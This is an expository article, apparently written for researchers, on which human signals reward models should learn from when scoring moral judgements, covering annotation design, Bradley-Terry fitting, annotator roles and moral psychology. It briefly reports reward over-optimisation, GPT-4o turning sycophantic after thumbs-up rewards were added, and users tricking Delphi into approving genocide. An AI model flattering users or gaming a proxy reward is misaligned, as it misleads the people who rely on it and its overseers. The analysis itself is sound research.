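# Which Human Signals Reward Models Should Learn From in Moral Evaluation

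## How a reward model learns from moral judgements

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a piece of text, usually an AI system's reply to a user, and returns a number estimating how good people would judge it to be. Developers of language models (systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text) need these scores because training by trial and error takes far more evaluations than people can supply. They therefore gather a limited set of human evaluations, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score everything else. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, compares the reward model with the environment in older kinds of reinforcement learning. In a game, fixed rules determine what earns points, whereas in RLHF the developers have to learn this from people.

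A reward model often scores responses for helpfulness or correctness. It can also score their moral quality, since users ask assistants whether somebody acted wrongly, and assistants give advice that may itself be cruel or dishonest. Moral questions don't come with an answer key as mathematics problems do, so developers have to rely on what they record from people. People give verdicts, emotional reactions and reasons, which may conflict even when they come from the same person.

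In an invented example, a nurse falsely tells a dying patient that his estranged son has called. A user describes the episode to an AI assistant and asks what to think of it. Reply A condemns the lie and reply B excuses it. Five annotators, the people whose evaluations become training data, compare the replies, and three prefer A.

### Collecting the evaluations

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides reward modelling into collecting preferences, modelling them and using the model. Collecting preferences involves several decisions, such as what to ask annotators and which answers to allow. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset built at the chip company Nvidia, for which three to five annotators judged each pair of responses to a prompt. They rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and several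 other qualities. Then they said which response was better and by how much (slightly, clearly or much), and explained why in writing. They could reject both responses but could not declare a tie.

These people agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar answers for each pair and averaged and rounded them. They discarded pairs where even those three answers were far apart (10%) or where the average rounded to zero (22%). Kappa then rose to 0.878.

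These rules make sense for helpfulness, but they would give odd results in the nurse case. Suppose all five annotators have only slight preferences, three for A and two for B. The three most similar answers are then the votes for A, so the pair enters the training data as a unanimous slight preference for condemning the lie. If only three people had seen the pair and split two to one, the average would round to zero and the pair would be dropped. In both cases, the rules remove the disagreement before fitting starts, though for a moral question it may be the most informative thing the annotators produced.

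### Fitting the scorer

The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a score. Some versions return several scores, one for each quality. Developers fit the model by adjusting its parameters until its scores match the recorded evaluations as closely as possible. They mostly do this in one of two ways.

Regression trains a reward model on ratings by minimising the squared difference between the model's score for a reply and the rating the reply received. When several people rate the same reply, the score with the smallest total squared error is the average of their ratings.

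The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, works on choices between pairs. It gives each reply a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two replies with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred, and as the gap widens, the probability for the higher-scored reply approaches one. The probability depends only on this gap, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as Lambert points out. A Bradley-Terry score is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores, and a high score does not show that a reply is morally acceptable.

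To fit the scores, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the choices people made. Write d for r(A) − r(B) and p for the resulting probability that an annotator prefers A. Three votes for A and two for B give a total loss of −3 ln p − 2 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 3/5. Solving the formula for d gives

d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41.

A 95:5 split would give a gap of ln(19), or about 2.94, which is about seven times as wide. No finite gap fits a unanimous vote exactly, so training on that pair alone would keep pushing the scores apart for as long as it ran. In practice, the same parameters must also fit thousands of other pairs, so a real model only approximates these values.

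The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each reply has a hidden strength and that each choice is a noisy reading of that strength. Under this assumption, the gap of 0.41 means that A is slightly better than B and that people sometimes misjudge them. But the gap would also be 0.41 if 60% of people were certain that the nurse did wrong and 40% were equally certain that she did not, so the formula cannot distinguish errors of judgement from disagreement.

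Ratings keep some of the information that choices lose, and using them can even reverse the result. Suppose the three annotators who prefer A rate it 4 and B 3, while the two who prefer B rate it 5 and A 1 (these figures are also invented). Everyone's ratings agree with their choices, but A averages 2.8 and B averages 3.8. Regression would therefore favour B, which excuses the lie, while Bradley-Terry favours A, which condemns it. Some variants of Bradley-Terry account for how strongly an annotator preferred the chosen reply, though Lambert reports that none has become standard.

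In the Nvidia data, annotators' choices correlated closely (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But among pairs with equal ratings, annotators consistently preferred one response 45.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues compared the fits on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two replies higher. Regression on helpfulness reached 93.0%, plain Bradley-Terry 91.5%, and a version that gave strong preferences more weight 92.7%. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that regression did much better across many starting models, though the gap was smaller for stronger ones. These results don't show which fit suits moral judgement, where a minority with strong feelings is much more likely than in a comparison of two summaries.

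### Signal and target

The signal is what the developers record, and the target is what they want the score to represent. The arithmetic above concerns only the signal, so even a perfect fit doesn't show that this signal was the right one to fit.

For one of the three annotators who chose reply A, the stated verdict might be the choice itself, the word "wrong", or a 2 out of 5 for the nurse's conduct. Her emotional response might be a sad expression that a camera records as she reads, a rise in heart rate, a self-report of anger, or a click on a reaction button. Her justification might be that a dying man is owed the truth, or that he could spend his last hours waiting for a second call. These signals all come from the same person responding to the same case, but they would train different scorers. Her sadness may be about the patient's loneliness rather than the lie. If the patient had been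 unconscious within minutes, the concern about him waiting for a second call would no longer apply, but the claim that he was owed the truth might.

The reward model's target could be what this annotator would conclude after reflection, what most people would accept, or whether the lie was in fact wrong. The role the developers give her determines which of these her answer can represent.

Some designers treat human moral ratings as correct by definition. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, collected human morality ratings for short descriptions of actions and used the ratings as the reward. At each of 1,000 steps, their software agent chose one of ten actions drawn from a pool of fifty and received that action's human rating plus random noise. Actions rated below 50 counted as bad. This design suits the study's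 purpose, which was to study how fast an agent learns human ratings, but it cannot reveal errors in the ratings because they define success.

Comparisons between signals can also be circular. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, measured how much binary choices, scores and written comments each contribute to recovering the preference that annotators jointly expressed. Binary choices carried most of the information, and the other two added a modest amount. But the target was itself a preference, which gave choices an advantage. The survey includes the caveat that how informative a kind of feedback is depends on the objective.

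### Optimising against the score

In the last step, the reward model is used to train another model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual loop. The model in training generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A simpler method, best-of-n, does not update the model. It generates n replies and keeps the highest-scoring one. Both methods search for text that scores well, so they are good at finding any unusual kind of reply that the reward model overrates.

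Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human. Smaller proxy models learned from 90,000 of its comparisons. The researchers then optimised against a proxy and watched both scores. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, peaked and fell. For best-of-n the gold score followed the curve

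R = d(α − βd),

where d now measures how far the optimised system has moved from the original one (it is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them), and α and β depend on the size of the proxy and its data. The peak comes at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The penalty for drift did not help in their reinforcement-learning runs. It acted like stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given distance, although they caution that this result may depend on their settings. This decline is called over-optimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target.

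Not every flaw in a proxy has this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant and so ranks all replies correctly, however hard anyone optimises against it. Random error is also fairly harmless. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, and the score and the noise are both normally distributed, the true score still rises with the proxy, only more slowly. The fall they observed in the true score must therefore come from noise with a different distribution, or from errors correlated with features that the optimised model can produce more of.

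This distinction matters a good deal for moral signals. An annotator who clicks the wrong button on the nurse case adds noise. Suppose instead that annotators favour reply A partly because it sounds indignant. On ordinary replies, indignation and sound judgement may go together often enough that nobody notices. But a model under heavy optimisation can keep adding indignation, and it may end up condemning harmless things such as surprise parties. The same signal could have worked well for choosing between two replies, so a designer cannot judge a signal only by how well it predicts people's choices on ordinary text.

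Researchers have also seen scores diverge from quality outside synthetic set-ups of this kind. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning using a proxy reward built from surface features of the text. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its commercial model GPT-4o, and the model became markedly sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had held sycophancy in check. A thumbs-up is a real human evaluation, but it records whether the user liked the answer, which was not quite what the training was meant to improve.

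More data helps, within limits. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift from the original model. A designer with more comparisons can thus optimise harder, but the returns are meagre: without its constants, the law has 500 times as many comparisons buying about 40% more gain. The pattern survived when random noise changed a third of the labels, if with a slightly looser fit. In these experiments, though, as in those of Gao and colleagues, a model supplied the labels and its scores were the target by definition. More labels brought the proxy closer to both at once. With human moral judgements, more labels bring the proxy closer to the signal, and any systematic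 distance between signal and target stays where it was.

### When another model writes the evaluations

People now provide only part of this data. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares the replies instead of a human annotator. According to Zhong and colleagues, the first such system, in 2022, took its harmlessness labels from a model and its helpfulness labels from people, so automation began with the more moral half of the work. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, writes that AI feedback eventually became the default. He estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, and an AI preference less than one cent. However, Nvidia released another human-annotated set, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), and Lambert reports that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

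He also repeats, only as a rule of thumb, the claim that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. If this holds, heavy optimisation is riskier with AI labels, because averaging tends to reduce noise but not bias.

Developers who switch to an AI judge still have to choose which human signal to use. The judge's standard comes from human writing, the human preferences used in its training, and the instructions in its prompt, which may include a "constitution", a list of principles that people wrote. Developers then check its verdicts against some kind of human label. If they ask the judge which reply about the nurse is more honest, it will probably pick A, but if they ask which one a grieving family would rather read, it may well pick B.

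## What an annotator's moral judgement is taken to stand for

Three of the five annotators preferred reply A, which condemns the nurse's lie. This gives the developers a reason to score A higher, but the kind of reason depends on why they asked the annotators. The developers may already have a view of kind lies and need people to apply it to more cases than they can read. They may be unsure whether the nurse did wrong and hope the annotators know better. Or they may think the public should decide how an assistant answers such questions, even if the developers would have preferred a different answer.

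Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for an annotator's judgement: extension, evidence and authority. Coyne argues that developers rarely make clear which one they have in mind. Whether they should record verdicts, emotions or reasons depends on the role, because a signal that serves one role well can be useless in another.

### Recruiting, asking and counting

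In the extension role, annotators answer as they think the designers would. If the company holds that a kind lie to a dying man is excusable, the three who chose A got it wrong, and the designers can simply overrule them. The company should recruit people whose answers match its own on trial cases and drop those whose answers stop matching. The question should be about the policy, for instance "Which reply best fits our guidelines on deception?" Since all the annotators are trying to give the designers' answer, it is sensible to check quality by how often they agree with each other and with answers the designers wrote. A three-to-two split means that the guidelines are unclear or that somebody misread them, and taking the majority is usually good enough.

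An annotator's judgement can be evidence about a moral fact or about what a community thinks. If the developers believe there is a fact about whether the nurse did wrong, they should recruit people who are well placed to know it, such as hospice staff, who have seen how patients react to such lies. Moral philosophers are a less obvious choice. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) cites studies in which professional ethicists were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as lay people. The developers might ask annotators, "Given what you know, did the nurse wrong the patient?" Agreement among people who judge separately is some evidence that they are right, though they may also share a prejudice.

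Coyne appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem to justify counting annotators' votes. If each annotator is right with a probability above one half, and they err independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its accuracy rises with the size of the group. At a probability of 0.6, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. At 0.4, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and adding people lowers that further. A developer can't learn from the theorem whether the annotators are right more than half the time.

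Developers who want evidence of community opinion need a representative sample, or else people with an unusually good sense of what others think. They might ask "Would most people here think that the nurse did wrong?" Agreement between annotators no longer shows quality, because a divided public ought to produce divided answers. The 60% is itself the finding, and rounding it up to a win for A would throw the finding away. (With five annotators it is a poor finding, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points.)

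Suppose 60 of 100 annotators judge that the nurse did wrong and 40 judge that she didn't. First, treat their votes as evidence about a fact, and assume that each annotator is independently right 60% of the time and that the developers started with even odds. Each vote against the nurse then multiplies the odds that she did wrong by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each vote for her divides them by 1.5. The final odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. If the votes are instead evidence about opinion, they show that about 60% of the public would condemn her. The Bradley-Terry gap is 0.41 in both cases. It is a fair summary of opinion, but it greatly understates the evidence about the fact if the annotators err independently, which people raised in the same culture mostly don't.

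In the authority role, annotators' judgements count because of who the annotators are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose verdict gives the designers a reason to act even if it gives them no reason to change their beliefs. He suggests that this authority comes from the annotators being a random or representative selection of the public, and from the designers consenting to be bound by them. A suitable question is "Should the assistant be able to excuse this lie?" Disagreement is normal, as it is in any parliament, so the level of agreement among annotators is not a useful measure. Majority rule is the usual starting point for counting votes, but it needs a moral defence, particularly where the same minority would lose every time. If option A beats option B by three votes to two, the designers must train towards A even if they think B is wiser.

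One objection is that paid annotators answer to the company and so can't have authority over it. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. The comparison is limited, since an agency's authority usually rests on a statute, while a company could ignore its panel at any time.

These roles can't always be combined. A company that selects annotators because they agree with it can't also claim that they have independent authority. Annotators' judgements can serve as both extension and evidence only if the designers want to follow the facts or public opinion. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because jurors tend to get things right and because the court picked them at random.

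### Three projects and what went wrong in them

Coyne takes OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, as an example of extension. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the researchers wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a chat room, and hired about 40 contractors partly for their agreement with the researchers. Coyne reports a soft cutoff of 75% for that agreement. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as those of the labellers and customers, and declined to claim that any of these was the right source. Calling the process "extension" is therefore Coyne's interpretation of a mixture of preferences. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, the team had only one person label most comparisons,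 so most disagreements were not recorded.

His example of evidence is Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The researchers largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd". They chose workers mainly for the sophistication of their conversations with the model. Workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, which would be bad for extension but isn't obviously bad for evidence. The researchers also noticed that workers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, because the replies in those conversations were harder to choose between. If they had selected workers by agreement, they might have lost the people one would want for the nurse case. However, the crowd was small, and roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80%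 of the data when the team first decided whom to keep.

The authority example is less convincing. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a classifier for toxic comments that models each annotator separately. A practitioner specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, and the system samples matching annotators, predicts how each would vote and combines the predictions. Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries with 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original dataset supplied, which changed 14% of the classifications. Coyne treats this as an example of authority because it concerns whose voice should count. But the moderator delegates little authority to the jurors, since the moderator chooses them and the system predicts their votes without showing them the comment.

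Gordon and colleagues do show how much disagreement a majority vote can hide. They cite earlier work on a toxicity task in which a classifier scored 0.95 against majority labels but 0.73 when the labels of other groups were properly counted (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect on this measure). The filtering of the Nvidia data similarly hides disagreement, which is reasonable if the labels are used for extension but would invalidate them as a poll.

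Coyne describes three ways confusion about roles can spoil a project. One is self-defeat, where parts of the design work against each other. Anthropic's researchers wanted independent judgements but discussed hard cases with the workers on a daily chat channel, which mixed the researchers' judgement into the workers'. OpenAI mostly wanted extension, but it tested whether applicants could recognise speech that was sensitive for different groups, which is a qualification for giving evidence. Coyne calls these minor cases and accepts that the chat channel may have been a practical necessity.

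Fragmentation comes from vague instructions. OpenAI told labellers to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but did not say by whose standard. If five annotators judge which reply about the nurse is "better", one may guess at company policy, another may report her own conviction and a third may think of what her neighbours would say. A three-to-two vote then combines answers to different questions. Coyne suggests, plausibly, that this partly explains the low agreement common in the field, but he does not test this.

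Misattribution occurs when a company describes its annotators in one role and uses them in another. For example, a company might remove every annotator who disagrees with its designers, then announce that the public decided how its assistant treats lies told out of kindness. The company would then appear to share responsibility for a decision for which it alone is responsible.

### The signal that suits each role

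Coyne doesn't compare verdicts with emotional responses or justifications, so what follows is an inference from his roles.

If an annotator's judgement is taken as an extension of the designers' own, the stated verdict is the preferred signal, because the designers want to know which reply they themselves would have chosen. A justification also helps by showing whether the annotator applied the guideline or reached the right answer by luck, and it gives the designers something to correct. An emotional reaction, such as sadness on reading about a patient, is useful to them only if it predicts their own answer.

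A developer who treats an annotator's moral judgement as evidence of whether an act is wrong has reason to use whichever signal is most accurate. If heart rate separated wrongful lies from harmless ones better than verdicts did, the developer would have no reason to insist on verdicts. It might even help that heart rate is involuntary, since an annotator can shade her verdict to please an employer more easily than she can control her pulse. But it is hard to measure heart rate's accuracy without using verdicts as the standard.

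How well emotional responses serve as evidence of people's opinions depends on the kind of opinion. Finding something offensive is almost the same as having an emotional response to it. But asking people is a better way to learn what they believe is wrong, because they flinch at many things they think are permissible, such as surgery.

Authority seems to require a considered verdict. A person votes deliberately, knowing what the vote is for, whereas a rise in heart rate happens to her. She has the standing to decide, but frowning isn't a decision. Even a frown that perfectly predicted her vote couldn't replace it, just as a parliament must still vote when a pollster already knows the result. People could vote to let their reactions steer the assistant, but then the authority would come from that vote. Voters don't have to justify their choices, though justifications matter if the group deliberates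 first. Google DeepMind (2020) named voting and broad-based deliberation as promising ways to give principles for AI widespread legitimacy. The role of authority also suffers most if annotators change their answers from one week to the next, because it is then unclear which answer is authoritative.

### What about a person an AI system should follow

The roles explain why an annotator's answer counts, but not which aspect of people an AI system should follow. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six candidates. The table uses invented replies to show how they differ when the user who describes the lie is the nurse herself.

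| Target | What the assistant follows | What it might do for the nurse | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Declares her blameless, because she typed "say I did nothing wrong" | Literal obedience can defeat her purpose |
| Expressed intentions | What she means | Helps her come to terms with what she did | She may intend something harmful or misinformed |
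| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Flatters her, because she keeps returning to flattering replies | People choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Tells her how patients react to such lies | A rational, informed person can still want to do harm |
| Interests | What is objectively good for her | Advises her to keep quiet and keep her job | What is good for her may wrong the family |
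| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | Gives a frank answer, if those values demand frankness | Somebody must choose the values |

Gabriel criticises revealed preferences most strongly. Many different reward functions fit the same observed behaviour, so behaviour alone can't show what a person wants. Some people also want to control or hurt others. And people who have had little all their lives may want little, which makes their preferences a poor guide to what they are owed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not sufficient for aligning AI with human values. The thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training were a revealed-preference signal.

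He favours values, or principles based on them, partly because principles can combine the other targets. For instance, a principle could let people direct the assistant as they like so long as nobody else gets hurt. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and proposes defining them as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. A developer could at least ask annotators about these criteria.

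A verdict on the nurse's conduct comes closest to the last row of the table. But Gabriel points out that in practice a system can only follow people's beliefs about value, not value itself, which raises the question of why those beliefs should count.

### From what people judge to what is right

The philosopher David Hume observed in 1739 that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. Applied to reward models, the objection runs as follows:

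1. The training data record facts about people: what they chose, said or felt.
2. No valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what is right.
3. So the data alone, however plentiful, do not establish that anything is right or wrong.
4. A reward model fitted to the data alone therefore has no claim to score moral quality. At best it scores what people take moral quality to be.

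Kim and colleagues take the second premise from the philosopher Daniel Singer and note that philosophers dispute how robust it is. An early form of the argument appeared in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies the argument to RLHF and to training on a written constitution, where the signal still records only whether an output matches an instruction.

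In the nurse case, the premise is that three of five annotators condemned the lie, and the conclusion is that the lie was wrong. A developer can make the argument valid by adding a premise such as "machines ought to have our values". Kim and colleagues accept this but reply that the same problem then applies to the new premise, which needs a justification that facts can't supply. An earlier version, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019), rejects that premise outright, since most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery.

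The objection seems sound, but its force depends on the role the annotators' judgements play. It matters very little for extension, where the designers supply the moral premise and the annotators only apply it to new cases. The designers may still be wrong about kind lies, and they have to defend their view as anybody else would.

Developers who want to know community opinion can reply that they never claimed to have found out what is right. Kim and colleagues discuss the Moral Machine, a website that collected over 30 million answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars, and find no fallacy in treating the results as a summary of cultural preferences. But the summary doesn't establish how a car should be built, and training a system to act on it requires someone to decide that the system ought to follow majority opinion. The website's designers had already made a moral judgement by leaving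 race out of the scenarios. Gabriel defends following a community's moral beliefs on practical grounds, arguing that shared beliefs help people to cooperate and limit malicious uses.

Treating an annotator's judgement as evidence about moral facts is harder to defend. Evidence doesn't have to entail its conclusion, and people are right to rely on a doctor's opinion even though it doesn't entail that a patient is ill. But medicine can check doctors' opinions against what happens to their patients. In their 2019 paper, Kim and colleagues raise this problem for a system that learned from professional ethicists' intuitions. They argue that nobody can tell whether the experts are accurate without first identifying valid principles in some other way. A developer might test annotators on cases that nobody seriously disputes, such as cruelty for fun, and trust those who do well. This is probably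 the best reply available, though it assumes that people who are reliable on easy cases are also reliable on harder ones like the nurse's.

Treating the annotator's judgement as an exercise of authority gives the cleanest answer, because it changes the conclusion to one about what the assistant should say. The missing premise is then political, roughly that a fairly chosen group may decide how a widely used assistant behaves. Political philosophy would have to supply the argument for it, but nobody would need to know whether the nurse did wrong. The drawback is that the score records the group's decision and no longer measures moral quality.

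Kim and colleagues would give human data a smaller role. In their scheme, an ethical principle implies a factual statement that must be true if an action is to be ethical, and researchers can check that statement by observation. For example, a principle might allow a lie only if the person deceived would have agreed to it beforehand, and researchers could survey patients to find out whether they would. This keeps facts and principles separate, but somebody still has to choose the principles, and people disagree about those too.

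### Splitting the work by role

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate tasks, each with its own role for annotators. The role depends mainly on the kind of standard that applies to the question. If something is true whatever anyone believes, such as the right dose of a medicine, annotators should give evidence about the fact. If a community's reactions make up the standard, as with offensiveness, they should give evidence about opinion. If reasonable people keep disagreeing and nothing independent settles the matter, he rules out evidence, which leaves extension or authority. A company's stake in how its product talks then favours extension, as does the wish to keep someone clearly responsible for harm, while democratic legitimacy favours authority.

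Philosophers dispute which of these descriptions fits the question of whether the nurse did wrong, but other parts of the case are easier to classify. Hospice staff can report how patients react when they discover such a lie. A poll can measure how many people it shocks. A representative panel could decide whether the assistant should take sides, and the company can choose the assistant's tone.

Some evidence suggests that splitting judgements helps. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who labelled helpfulness and safety separately agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% for a single overall preference. However, the paper split judgements by quality, not by role, and higher agreement is an improvement only where agreement is the right test. It is also not yet clear how far people can judge the parts of a moral question separately.

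Splitting leaves developers with several scores and no rule for combining them. Coyne admits this, but points out that a single combined score already includes weights that no one openly chose. As with everything else, he would ask whether the designers should set the weights, look for evidence about them, or let the public decide.

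## Stated verdicts and what they reflect

A stated verdict is an explicit moral answer, such as the word "wrong", a rating, or a choice between two options. It is the cheapest signal to collect, and regression and Bradley-Terry models can use it directly. But a verdict is an answer only to the question the annotator thought she was being asked, and moral questions that sound alike can have different answers.

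### Is it bad, wrong, or her fault?

The psychologist Bertram Malle divides moral judgements into four classes. Evaluations call something good or bad. Norm judgements concern what is permitted, required or forbidden. Wrongness judgements condemn an act, usually an intentional one. Blame judgements are about a person and depend on her reasons and on what she could have prevented. Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Modern Moral Psychology*, also separate moral judgements from moral sanctions such as punishment, which are things people do in response. Reward models mostly learn from comparisons, and an annotator who says one act is worse than another could be comparing them in any of these ways.

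Accidents show the differences well. Cushman (2015) describes a simple case in which someone serves a white powder that may be sugar or poison, and that she may believe to be either. Suppose a woman sweetens a visitor's coffee from a jar she believes holds sugar, but it holds poison and he dies. In another version, she believes the jar holds poison, but it holds sugar and he enjoys his coffee. The table gives the answers one would expect from the research described below it.

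| Question | Fatal accident | Failed poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is what happened bad? | Yes, a man died | Hardly, he had a sweet coffee |
| Is it forbidden? | Serving poison is, but sweetening coffee isn't | Yes |
| Was it wrong? | Mostly no | Yes |
| Is she to blame? | Only if she should and could have checked the jar | Yes, for trying |
| Does she deserve punishment? | Some people will say so, because he died | Yes, though perhaps less than if he had died |
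| Which is worse? | This one, by its result | This one, by her intention |

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) reports experiments comparing the roles of consequence, causation, belief and desire in moral judgement. Participants judged wrongness and permissibility mainly by the agent's state of mind, but their judgements of blame and punishment also depended on whether she caused harm. According to the science magazine Nautilus, Cushman thinks a primitive "you caused it, you should suffer" response never quite goes away, though knowing the person's intentions can sometimes override it.

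Children seem to acquire these judgements at different times. Between the ages of four and eight, they increasingly judge by intention instead of outcome (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013). This change came first in their judgements of who was naughty and only later limited the punishment they thought was deserved, which suggests that judgements of wrongness and punishment differ in more than vocabulary. A review by Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, adds praise and judgements of character, and again finds that people weigh intentions and outcomes differently for each.

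According to Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), people who decide that an agent acted unintentionally assign blame by considering whether she should have prevented the event, and then whether she could have. The woman would have had no reason to check a jar clearly labelled "sugar", but she would have had one if somebody had warned her that morning about rat poison in the kitchen. The warning doesn't change her intention, so an annotator could reasonably change their answer about blame without changing their answer about whether she meant any harm.

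People can judge an act wrong without judging it forbidden. According to Big Think's summary of the research, many people say that pulling a lever that kills one person and saves five is both wrong and permissible. A developer who treats "permissible" as the opposite of "wrong" would record these answers as contradictory.

A user might describe the fatal coffee case and get two replies, one telling the woman that she did nothing wrong and the other telling her to accept responsibility. An annotator thinking about wrongness may prefer the first reply, and one thinking about blame may prefer the second, even if they agree about what happened and what follows from it. In the reward model's training data, their choices look like moral disagreement. Developers can avoid this particular problem by asking annotators about wrongness and blame separately, though this requires more questions per case.

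### ETHICS, Social Chemistry and Delphi

Early attempts to teach language models moral judgement each asked a different question. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples covering justice, virtue, duty, utility and commonsense morality. For the commonsense part, crowdworkers wrote short first-person scenarios in which the narrator clearly did or clearly did not do something wrong. Other workers checked the scenarios, and the researchers dropped those without strong agreement. The researchers took longer scenarios from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where users vote on who is at fault in a dispute, and kept only posts on which voters almost all agreed.

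These choices gave ETHICS reliable labels, but the forum's voters judged blame while the crowdworkers judged wrongness. Because of the agreement filter, a model can also do well on this part of ETHICS without having learned anything about cases that divide people, like the nurse's lie.

Social Chemistry 101 (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) recorded more about each judgement. Workers read about 104,000 everyday situations and wrote about 292,000 "rules of thumb" for them, such as "it is unkind to lie to someone who is dying". They then gave each rule separate labels, including how good or bad the action is, how much social pressure there is to do it or avoid it, whether it is legal, and how many people would probably agree. The data can therefore show that an action is bad but legal, or good but not expected of anyone.

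*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million judgements from five sources, including the ETHICS and Social Chemistry datasets. A user typed in an action and received a short verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". In the team's own tests, people accepted about 92% of the answers. But after the team released a public demo, users soon found they could get Delphi to approve of terrible things, including genocide, by adding that the action would make everybody happy.

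The main published criticism came from Talat, Blix and colleagues in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They argued that Delphi had learned an average of crowdworkers' opinions and presented it as a moral ruling. In their view, this gave the opinions of a small, unrepresentative group an authority nobody had granted them and left no one accountable for the result. Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype meant to describe people's moral judgements, not prescribe them, and that nobody should use it for advice. They added that AI systems already act in situations with moral content, so refusing to teach them anything about morality isn't neutral.

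The reply is fair about the training data. But if crowdworkers' verdicts are only evidence of what a community thinks, the output should report opinion, for example by giving the share of people who would object. "It's wrong" reads as a claim about the act. A reward model avoids this awkwardness only because nobody sees its verdicts, and developers still treat its scores as rulings when they train another model on them.

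### Asking the same people again

Like most developers, all three projects treated a person's verdict as fixed, so that collecting it once was enough. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested this assumption by asking people the same questions on several days. They recruited 1,410 people online for up to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. In each session, a participant made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life to be gained, the number of dependent children, drinking habits, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks and analysed the 404 who had valid answers from at least three sessions.

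Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and which side of the screen each patient appeared on, so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats. In two easy pairs, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two harder pairs, two facts favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four facts favoured each patient.

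For each pair, the researchers identified which patient each participant chose more often, then counted how often the participant chose the other. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and significantly more often when some facts favored one patient and some favored the other.

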